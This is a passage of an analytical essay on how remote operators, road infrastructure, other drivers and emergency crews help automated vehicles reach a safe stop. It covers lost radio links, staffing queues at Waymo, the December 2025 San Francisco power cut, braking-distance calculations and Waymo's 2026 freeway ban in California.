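If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer stop the car properly. The ADS can't be relied on to stop it either, because it was not designed for this place, which is why it requested help. The car might hit a worker, or brake at full force and cause a rear-end crash. Brettin and colleagues call this an undefined state because nobody has specified what the car will do.

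The problem also arises with remote assistance. When the advice stops arriving, the ADS is still driving, but it is outside its ODD and without the advice it was relying on.

A better connection would make the failure rarer, but the link depends on phone masts and on how many other people are using the network, neither of which the manufacturer controls. Suppose the link fails once in every 10,000 minutes of remote operation. If a fleet of 1,000 cars needs five minutes of guidance per car per day, it will average one failure every two days. A second network helps only if the same power cut or crowd does not disable both.

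Brettin and colleagues also consider the case where the construction site is inside the ODD. The ADS could then stop safely if the link failed, but they question why it would need a remote operator there. This objection is too strict, because an ADS may be able to cross a junction and still benefit from a second opinion about it. Robotaxi companies use remote assistance in this way.

### Remote operation only where the car can stop alone

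Their solution is to give remote operation its own ODD, which covers only conditions where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) without the link. Either the ADS or a separate system built only for this purpose, such as Safe Halt, can perform the manoeuvre. The rule applies to both remote driving and remote assistance.

The effect is easiest to see with sets. Let *A* be the ODD of the ADS, *T* the conditions in which a remote operator can handle the car, and *M* those in which the car can reach an adequate minimal risk condition (MRC) by itself. The rule permits remote operation in

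*T* ∩ *M*,

the conditions that belong to both *T* and *M*. Because a manufacturer should define *A* so that the car can always stop there, *A* lies inside *M*. The operator therefore extends the service only to conditions in *T* ∩ *M* that are outside *A*. If the car can stop by itself only where it can also drive by itself, *M* equals *A* and the operator adds no new places.

So the proposal only works if stopping is easier than driving, which is plausible in many places. A car driving through roadworks has to interpret temporary signs and work out which lane markings are valid, but to stop there it may only need to follow its current path for another 30 metres without hitting anyone.

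Brettin and colleagues illustrate the rule with a highway with an 80 km/h speed limit. The ADS can drive there in dry weather but not in rain. The stopping system also works in rain, so a remote operator can take over when a shower starts. Neither works in snow. An authority might therefore license the service for the summer but not for the winter.

Brettin and colleagues concede that a system able to stop the car in all these conditions is in effect a Level 4 system, because nobody is there to take over if it fails. Companies often turn to remote operation because such a system is hard to build. But if the car can stop itself, the manufacturer no longer has to prove that the radio link is reliable enough for safety to depend on it, which they consider close to impossible. They have not built or tested such a system.

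Driving very slowly is an easier way to satisfy the rule, at least on roads where a sudden stop is harmless. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can take control of a robotaxi as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h) and never exceeding 10 mph (16 km/h). At that top speed, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as it loses its link stops within 2.5 metres.

Waymo has a tool for cars that have stopped somewhere more dangerous, in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo insists in its letter that it does not use remote driving, although the tool comes close to SAE International's definition of it. By February 2026, staff had used the tool only in training. If the connection dropped midway, the car would still be partly in the lane, but probably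 no worse off than before.

### After the stop: staying, rejoining or limping

What the operator should do after a safe stop depends on why the car stopped. Kröger and Brettin list 27 reasons for an MRM. Seventeen arise while the car is within its ODD, including crashes, software errors, flash ice and passengers who interfere violently with the driving. Four concern the limits of the ODD, and six are events that the designers did not expect or allow for. One of the 17 is a long interruption of the radio connection, which also prevents the operator from helping the car remotely.

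Kröger and Brettin then built scenario trees for five of the reasons, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight knowledgeable participants. Each tree starts from one cause, such as a failure of the internal power supply, and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions. Every branch ends in a final state. Kröger and Brettin did not assign probabilities to the branches.

In most of the cases Kröger and Brettin examined, the car could begin its manoeuvre safely and reach an MRC. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or of its own design, so they asked whether someone should monitor such cars all the time. Many branches ended with the car returning to traffic for a while, in some cases with a partly defective ADS. This gives the operator extra responsibility, including monitoring the car after it moves off.

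The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it drive to a better place at reduced capability. Leaving it in a live motorway lane is rarely acceptable for long, but moving it is also dangerous. The link may fail partway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to move. On the hard shoulder the operator has more time, and may reasonably keep the car there even after the fault has cleared, because merging from a standstill into fast traffic could be riskier than waiting.

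In the invented example earlier, a car stopped in a live lane had a 1.2% chance of a crash per hour. If limping to the shoulder carries a 0.5% chance of a crash, it is worth doing only when the car would otherwise be stopped in the lane for more than about 25 minutes. An operator therefore needs to know how long the recovery crew will take to arrive as well as what is wrong with the car.

In some places, both choices carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest that manufacturers exclude these places from the ODD or design the car to drive a little further, even when impaired, before it stops.

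Existing rules offer the operator little guidance. The EU's rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its MRC only after self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone, and they leave the procedure to the manufacturer's manual. German and Swiss rules add some duties for the operator. Kröger and Brettin found no rules on how to remove a car whose fault persists, or on how to treat a partial failure, such as the loss of a backup power supply. Read literally, the EU condition would prevent a car with a broken radar from driving slowly out of a live lane, because the fault remains.

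### Who answers, and how quickly

The companies' letters and follow-up answers contain the most detailed public figures on remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares them. The delays in the table are one-way signal times between the car and the operator.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Can staff move the car directly? |
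|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms (US) or 250 ms (Philippines) | Only by prompting a stopped car to creep at 2 mph |
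| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms | No |

The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Since the ADS keeps driving while it waits for advice, a few tenths of a second should seldom matter. A person needs much longer than that to pick up a request, understand the scene and answer. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

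Waymo is also the only company of the seven with remote staff abroad. About half its assistants work in the Philippines and must hold a Philippine driving licence. The senator's office objects that this licence does not test their knowledge of American road rules. Only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

Working conditions vary by company. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days.

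In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reported in August that the company was deploying cars in 15 American cities, up from six in February.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo says a raw count would mislead because its cars resolve most requests by themselves before anyone answers. That is fair, but the company could publish the number of requests that staff answered.

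### How many people a fleet needs

Without those figures, people outside the companies can only illustrate the workload with hypothetical numbers. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes one minute, the requests add up to 1,000 minutes of work per hour, which keeps about 17 people busy. If each car asks every ten minutes, the work rises to 6,000 minutes per hour, and the fleet needs 100 people.

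Even in the first case, 17 people are too few in practice, because requests come in bunches. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula for telephone queues gives an average wait of nearly three minutes with 17 people on duty. With 20, the wait falls to about six seconds, so a slight shortage of staff can leave many cars waiting.

Now suppose 20 people are on duty when conditions change and every car starts to need help after each ten minutes of driving. The staff can answer 20 requests a minute, but the cars initially send 100. After ten minutes, about half the fleet would be standing still. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once only 200 cars are moving, because together they send 20 requests a minute. The other 800 are standing still, each for about 40 minutes.

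In this example, the cars and the link work normally, and the staff answer at their usual speed. Hiring 80 more people for such an event would be expensive, and they would have little to do on other days. Reducing the number of requests, or giving the cars something better to do than wait, would help more.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E utility substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

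Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in the cars' requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in answering questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city replied in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this timeline.

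| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark; Waymo's cars cope for several hours |
| 14:20 | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car in the way |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
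| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. One car could make several of these stops, although the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes the figure as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as queuing behind other traffic. Over 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, and SFCTA counts at least 63 such retrievals.

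The percentage understates the event's effect on the emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. One stopped car blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars. The city recorded at least four and considers its count incomplete because staff were too busy to write everything down.

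Judging by Waymo's figures, the total number of requests was probably not the main problem. Spread evenly over the 11 hours, the 7,000 crossings would have kept only about 11 people busy, even if every one had required a minute of someone's time. Either the requests came very close together, or each took much longer than usual, or few of the staff on duty could answer them, because Waymo passes a request only to an assistant certified for that type. Waymo has not published enough to show which of these factors mattered most.

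Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warned that an earthquake or flood could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. Waymo attributes the slow answers to the backlog. A car at a junction gets no answer whether the connection is broken or the assistant is busy. Waymo designs its cars to find a place to pull over when they lose contact, but that evening cars with a pending request stayed where they were. If the cars had treated a missing answer as a lost connection after a set time, they would have cleared some of the junctions, provided there was somewhere to pull over.

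According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems largely right, although the software is designed to make a car wait on the approach to a junction for as long as it takes. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

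Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having lost power, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This reduces the demand on operators, in line with the load calculation. However, the ADS then decides by itself more often at dark junctions, where a mistake could cause a crash instead of a delay.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March and doubted whether the promised changes were sufficient. Their doubts had some basis, as the city's filing describes an evening in June 2025 when dispatchers called the same hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. KQED later reported that one supervisor had demanded an explanation for another traffic breakdown,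 on 4 July 2026.

### Do people undo the benefit of automation?

Kröger and Brettin find it paradoxical that automated driving, which engineers created to remove people as the main cause of accidents, now needs remote operators to make up for its shortcomings. They expect these operators to make mistakes, because an operator may go from having nothing to do to an urgent problem within seconds and may be responsible for several cars at once. Experience should reduce the errors. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey makes a similar complaint, urging companies that promise to end human error to be honest about how much human help they use.

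Kröger and Brettin wrote about privately owned cars, but the only substantial record for testing the idea comes from robotaxi fleets. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. The record covers the cars and their remote staff together, so it shows that relying on remote staff has not cancelled the safety benefit, but not how safe the ADS would be alone.

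The amount of human work is also small. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. In February, Waymo's cars covered more than four million miles and 400,000 paid trips in a week, which works out to one hour of remote staff time for every 340 miles, or less than two minutes per trip. A human driver averaging 15 mph would need about 23 hours to drive 340 miles. These figures leave out the crews who fetch stranded cars and the staff who talk to passengers, but include the time assistants spend waiting for requests.

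Many fatal errors by human drivers happen when they are driving at speed while distracted, tired or drunk. A remote assistant answering a question about a stationary car has little opportunity to cause a crash in this way. The assistant also answers similar requests throughout a shift, whereas a Level 3 user almost never practises taking over.

The senator's office describes a case, investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. All seven companies had said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. An ADS can reject a suggested path if it detects an obstacle there. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it requested help because its own assessment was uncertain. If the road beside a school bus is empty, there is also no obstacle to make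 the car stop.

Motional reports that remote assistance has not contributed to any crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility treated their answers on this point as confidential, so nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate. Motional also says that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% in 2026. That is good evidence that its cars have become better at handling these obstacles without help, but the percentages don't show whether the cars request help less often overall.

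The stronger objection to relying on remote staff is that a whole fleet shares them. On the evening of the power cut, Waymo's cars drew on a common pool of assistants, so a rise in requests from one district could slow the answers for every car. Thousands of human drivers also faced dark traffic signals, and some no doubt handled them badly, but each decided alone, so one driver's hesitation did not make drivers across the city hesitate.

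A company can limit this by matching the number of cars to the number of people available. Zoox told the senator that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, calls in more staff, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. The last measure works only if the company acts early, because cars already on the road may need help to leave it.

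## What other road users, roads and emergency crews contribute

When an automated car brakes to a stop, the driver behind is usually the first person who has to respond, and must do so almost at once, often without knowing why the car is stopping. A remote operator may take seconds to answer, and a recovery crew may take an hour to arrive.

### The gap behind a braking car

Suppose one car is following another at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The car in front brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, and stops in 12.1 metres (*v*²/2*a*). The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, covering 20.8 metres, and then brakes at 6 m/s², covering another 16.1 metres, or 36.9 metres in all. To avoid a collision, the second car needs a gap equal to the difference between the two stopping distances, about 25 metres.

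If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s² instead, it takes 32.2 metres to stop. Subtracting as before gives a gap of less than 5 metres, but this is too small, because the two cars come closest while both are still moving. The follower keeps catching up until its speed has fallen to that of the car in front. This happens *t* seconds after the front car starts to brake, where

3*t* = 6(*t* − 1.5),

so *t* = 3. By then the front car is 13.5 metres (½ × 3 × 3²) behind where it would have been at a steady speed, and the follower is 6.75 metres (½ × 6 × 1.5²) behind. The gap has shrunk by the difference, which is also 6.75 metres, so the follower needs about 7 metres.

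A driver 15 metres behind would therefore hit the first car at about 39 km/h but stay at least 8 metres from the second. On a motorway at 130 km/h, the same driver needs a gap of 81 metres to avoid hitting a car that brakes at 8 m/s², but only 13.5 metres if the car brakes at 4 m/s². Under Regulation No. 157, a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) should aim not to exceed 4 m/s².

Under gentle braking, the car at 50 km/h needs 20 more metres of clear road ahead than it would under harder braking. A car can check for this space only if it can still detect what is ahead, which is impossible for a car that has lost its remote driver and has no automated driving system (ADS) of its own.

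### Braking after a lost connection

Several developers of remote driving have chosen to make the car brake immediately when it loses its radio link. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice against the following distances that people actually keep. The proposal to allow remote operation only where the car can stop by itself is based on this earlier simulation.

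About 186,000 starting scenes came from drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit, each taken from a moment when one vehicle was clearly following another. In each scene, the front vehicle lost its link and braked in a straight line, either at 3.41 m/s², a plausible rate for an ordinary driver in an emergency, or at half that rate. The follower braked after a fixed reaction time.

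Brettin and colleagues used two models of the follower. In one, it brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s². In the other, a standard model from traffic research, it adjusts its braking to the gap and the closing speed, so it often brakes less firmly at first. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a collision. Where there are two figures, the lower comes from the constant-braking model.

| Follower's reaction time | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front vehicle brakes at half that rate |
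|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These percentages are not crash rates, because successive frames of the same two vehicles count as separate scenes and the simulation leaves out how often links fail. The follower cannot swerve in the simulation, and the recordings cover only one stretch of road. Brettin and colleagues present the result as a plausibility check, and it can support little more than that.

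The constant-braking figures are nevertheless more robust than they look. If two vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, whether they collide depends only on the time gap and the reaction time. The 27% is therefore roughly the share of scenes in which people were driving less than a second and a half behind the vehicle ahead. This also explains why stronger brakes did not help. With both vehicles braking at 6.5 m/s² and a one-second reaction time, the second model still produced collisions in 10% of scenes.

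Brettin and colleagues add that a lost radio link is unusually hard for others to anticipate. In fog, following drivers can expect sudden braking, and a driver whose windscreen is shattered by a stone can still slow down in a controlled way. But a lost link is invisible from outside and leaves nobody in control. The resulting collisions would add to those that already happen, and they would be much more severe if the vehicle behind were a lorry, even at urban speeds.

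In their later article on remote operation, Brettin and colleagues also argue that a manoeuvre that takes no account of the car's surroundings should not be called an MRM, even if it happens to end in a minimal risk condition (MRC).

Researchers in Munich had earlier proposed that the remote driver keep a "free corridor" ahead of the car, long enough for it to stop in. This protects people in front, but a short corridor forces the car to brake almost as hard as it can, which again risks a collision from behind.

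### Counting on strangers to react

Safety engineers already count the reactions of people outside the vehicle in the manufacturer's favor. ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through the "timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with outside help. These people include the driver, passengers and anyone near the vehicle.

The standard sorts hazards into four classes. C0 hazards are generally controllable. As a rough guide, at least 99% of drivers or other road users can avoid harm in C1, at least 90% can in C2, and fewer than 90% can in C3. Engineers combine this class with how severe the injuries could be and how often the situation occurs to decide how rigorous the safety measures must be, on a scale from A to D.

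The manufacturer has less to do when the drivers behind are more capable of responding to a fault. For example, a fault might make a car brake sharply for no reason, in a situation that arises every day, with likely injuries in the lowest class that counts. The manufacturer then has to meet level B if the hazard is in C3, but ordinary quality management is enough if it is in C1.

If these thresholds are applied loosely to the simulation, the hazard's class depends on how hard the car in front brakes. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, 53–73% of scenes ended without a collision under the harder braking, which would put the hazard in C3. At half that braking rate, 93–94% did, which would put it in C2. This is only an illustration, because the standard's thresholds are percentages of people, not scenes.

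Controllability describes what people can do after a hazard has arisen, but an ADS also needs assumptions about what they will do next during normal driving. If it assumed that any car might swerve into its path at any moment, it could hardly drive in traffic.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017, turns such assumptions into formulas. Its rules resemble ordinary driving advice, such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. For one car following another, the minimum distance is

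*d* = *v*₂ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₂ + *a*ρ)²/2*b*ₘᵢₙ − *v*₁²/2*b*ₘₐₓ,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the front and rear cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and afterwards brakes at no less than *b*ₘᵢₙ. The front car brakes at no more than *b*ₘₐₓ.

With *a* = 0, this calculation gives the earlier figure of 25 metres. If the rear car might still be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the trouble starts, the distance rises to about 35 metres.

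Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes the rear car responsible for keeping a safe following distance. An automated car that follows the rules can still be in a crash if another driver breaks them. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it does not protect the car's passengers from being hit. An engineer designing a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) therefore has to plan for the distances drivers actually keep, many of which are too short.

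The values matter as much as the formula. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour, such as how hard they may brake. Whoever applies the standard must choose the numbers. Brettin and colleagues cite a study by Certad and colleagues (2023) that derived a deceleration of about 2 m/s² from the same drone recordings. If the follower in the opening example braked no harder than that, the gap needed behind a gently stopping car would rise from 7 metres to 37 metres.

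### Shoulders, signs and digital guidance

Roads can be built to make a safe stop easier. The oldest way is to provide a hard shoulder, but some motorways, including a number in England, use the former shoulder as a traffic lane and provide separate refuges instead. If refuges are 1.6 kilometres apart and a damaged car can continue for 30 seconds at 90 km/h, it can travel 750 metres. If faults occur at random points along the road, the car will reach a refuge about 47% of the time (750/1,600).

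In *Risikobewertung unterschiedlicher Umsetzungsszenarien des Überführens eines automatisch gesteuerten Fahrzeugs*, a report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, Meyna, Heinrich and colleagues compare stopping in the lane with stopping on the shoulder. They expect stopping in the lane to be more dangerous in normal circumstances, but in both places the danger usually ends only when somebody has secured the scene.

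An overhead sign can do part of this from a distance. In the invented example of a car stopped in a live lane, the chance of a crash was 1.2% over an hour. If a control centre uses the sign to close the lane after five minutes and nine out of ten drivers move over in time, the chance falls to about 0.2%. If nobody tells the centre for 20 minutes, it is nearly 0.5%. The sign's benefit therefore depends on how soon the car, its operator or a passing driver reports the stop.

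Roadworks pose a harder problem, because many automated cars may reach the limit of their operational design domain (ODD) at the same spot. TransAID, a European research project that began in 2017, studied these transition areas and designed several services for road operators. One sends cars a path through the roadworks so that they need no handover, and another spreads the take-over requests over a longer stretch of road. If a user does not respond, a third guides the car to a safe place to stop before the lanes narrow.

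The third service needs enough bays. Suppose 300 Level 3 cars an hour approach the roadworks and one user in 100 fails to take over. Three cars an hour then need a bay, each for 20 minutes. If they arrive at random and there is only one bay, half of them will find it full. With two bays, one car in five will find no free bay, and with three, about one in 16.

INFRAMIX, another European project of the same period, produced a scale for rating the digital help a road provides. The last column applies the scale to the motorway car with the failed radar.

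| Support level | What the road provides | What the motorway car gains |
|---|---|---|
| E | Ordinary signs and markings only | Nothing beyond what its cameras can read in the rain |
| D | A digital map with fixed signs | The position of the next refuge |
| C | Current speed limits, warnings and closures in digital form | Advance notice that the shoulder is shut |
| B | Data from roadside sensors on individual vehicles | Some of the view that its radar has lost |
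| A | Guidance to single vehicles or groups | Instructions to nearby automated cars to leave a gap |

Shoulders, refuges and overhead signs are in everyday use. Some European motorways and car models also exchange short-range radio warnings, for example about a stationary vehicle. Levels A and B are still largely limited to trials. The TransAID researchers tested their services mainly in traffic simulations and tried parts of them with a small number of vehicles. Their work shows that the idea is workable, but not how it would perform on a busy motorway. A manufacturer cannot yet rely on such guidance when designing a stop, and a car that could stop safely only with level B support would have to stay off most roads.

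### Making room for one another

Drivers help a struggling car most by letting it in. A car starting from rest on the shoulder and accelerating at 3 m/s² needs 12 seconds to reach 130 km/h. In that time it loses 217 metres, or six seconds, to traffic already moving at that speed. With two seconds' margin, it needs a gap of eight seconds. If vehicles in the nearest lane arrive at random at a rate of *q* per second, the average wait for a gap of *T* seconds is

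(e^(*qT*) − 1)/*q* − *T*.

The car waits about nine seconds when traffic flows at 600 vehicles an hour, 32 seconds at 1,200 and about 100 seconds at 1,800. A driver who sees the car signalling and moves over can end the wait at once.

For each lane change on the way to the shoulder, Meyna and colleagues identify conditions that must all be met, including suitable traffic, a successful feasibility check and no unexpected event. The car may have to repeat the check several times while its condition worsens. For a change into a faster lane, they propose a radio message to warn the driver already in that lane. If the car is badly impaired, they rule out lane changes and have it stop where it is.

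SAE International's document on cooperative driving distinguishes four kinds of message that could support such a manoeuvre. The first three give a vehicle's state, its planned actions, or a proposed joint plan for others to agree to. The fourth is an instruction from an authorised sender that others must follow. For the motorway car, the first two would warn traffic behind. With the third, neighbouring vehicles could agree to open a gap before the car moves across, but only if they have compatible equipment.

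Lorries in a platoon exchange braking commands over a radio link, which lets them drive close together and coordinate their stops. At 80 km/h, lorries 10 metres apart have a time gap of 0.45 seconds, too short for a human driver to react. If each lorry brakes as hard as the one ahead but starts a tenth of a second later, the gap shrinks by only about 2 metres. But if the link fails just before an emergency stop, the short gap becomes dangerous. The lorries therefore have to widen their gaps as soon as communication becomes unreliable, while they can all still brake gently.

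Truck makers have demonstrated platoons on public roads with drivers on board. Coordinated MRMs among driverless vehicles from different manufacturers are still a research topic.

### Cones, police and California's freeway ban

Road crews and police officers also control traffic to keep people safe. They close a lane with cones, wave vehicles through a junction or slow traffic on a whole motorway. These measures work only if drivers understand and obey them, and Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to obey them in 2026.

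*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the first series of incidents. In six cases in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

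Waymo said the ADS had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is more instructive. A coned-off lane can appear to be the emptiest part of the road even though people are working there on foot, so a car choosing a place for an MRM could make the same mistake.

After the May events, Waymo restricted freeway driving, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also let its remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

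The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A second incident followed on Interstate 280 the next day. Potter gives both dates in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The second incident involved a traffic break. In a traffic break, California Highway Patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, so that crews farther ahead can clear debris or a crash from an empty road (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A Waymo car tried to get past. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, it moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

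This matters even if the car hits nobody. Suppose the patrol leads traffic at 50 km/h for three kilometres on a road where cars normally travel at 105 km/h. The slow group takes 216 seconds instead of 103, which gives workers at the far end nearly two minutes without traffic. A car that passes the patrol halfway and speeds up to 105 km/h arrives 57 seconds into that period, when the workers have good reason to think the road is empty.

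The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November and announced the restriction on 17 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that it applies to the company's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. In an email quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the department referred to an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective action. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The department has set no date for their return.

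Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collision or injury. It also paused driverless freeway trips outside California, where the order did not apply. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had offered these trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

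Waymo then filed two recalls, which The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* dates to Thursday 19 November. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that the recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, again without collisions or injuries. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The interim remedy is to stop the cars from using freeways, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent one.

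The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Waymo's cars had not always stayed stopped when a police officer signalled them to, and the company had corrected the software before it filed the recall. Following hand signals is harder than obeying a traffic light because the car has to identify who is directing traffic, interpret the gestures, give them priority over the traffic lights and remember the instruction if a van hides the officer. Hogan asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer.

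Waymo called these events largely isolated, and Hogan thinks its cars avoid obstacles well enough that the traffic break would probably not have ended badly. The DMV was more concerned that the incidents kept happening. The June filing lists 13 entries in 38 days, and the November documents list 11 incidents in 40 days, after the remedy. The rate per mile may have fallen if Waymo drove more freeway miles in the autumn, but the June software had not solved the problem, so the restriction seems justified even without an injury.

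The ban also compensates for a weakness in Waymo's cars. After they proved unreliable around roadworks, the state stopped allowing them on freeways. This protects road crews immediately, but it makes passengers' trips longer and puts more robotaxi traffic on city streets.

### Blocking emergency crews

A stopped car can also make it harder for those around it to help. Robotaxis that blocked emergency crews prompted new rules in Texas, including a requirement for emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Sierra Daily News reports that local emergency officials in California can now order automated vehicles out of an incident area.

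San Francisco had the same problem on a larger scale during the December 2025 power cut. Brettin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tandon and colleagues, who analysed incident reports and found cases where automated vehicles' fallback behaviour had itself obstructed traffic.

A fire crew can usually get a driver who is blocking their engine to move by sounding the horn or shouting. If an empty robotaxi is in the way, someone has to reach the company by phone, get the car to respond or move it by hand, and each of these takes time the crew needs for the emergency.

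The risk of blocking a fire engine rises steeply when many robotaxis stop in the same district. Suppose a city has 5,000 blocks of narrow street, and one stopped car is enough to close a block. On an ordinary day, with 20 robotaxis stopped in different blocks, a fire engine driving through 15 blocks has about a 6% chance of meeting one. If a blackout strands 200 robotaxis in a third of the city and the fire engine's route lies entirely in that area, the chance is about 85%.

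Real streets are usually wide enough to pass a stranded car, so the true figures would be much lower. But the comparison shows why an average day is a poor test, especially because the event that strands the cars can also increase emergency calls.

### Duties that nobody agreed to

Counting the surroundings as a party to compensation raises an obvious objection. The manufacturer chose to build the car and the company chose to operate it, but the driver behind, the road worker and the fire crew chose neither. Giving them part of the responsibility seems to let a business pass its unfinished work to strangers.

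Duties on the road seldom depend on an agreement with a particular vehicle's owner. Drivers have to keep a safe distance from the car ahead and slow down for an obstruction, regardless of who built the car or what caused the obstruction. They take on these duties when they choose to drive. Police officers, fire crews and road authorities have duties because of their public role, and a recovery firm may have them under a contract. All of them can receive instructions, prepare, and explain afterwards what they did.

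Weather and chance do not respond to a vehicle's failure. Rain may continue after a car loses its radar, and an empty lane at the right moment is luck. A designer can estimate how often such conditions will occur, limit the ODD accordingly and keep a reserve. Small children belong partly in the same category, because an engineer must plan for what they may do and cannot rely on them to make room.

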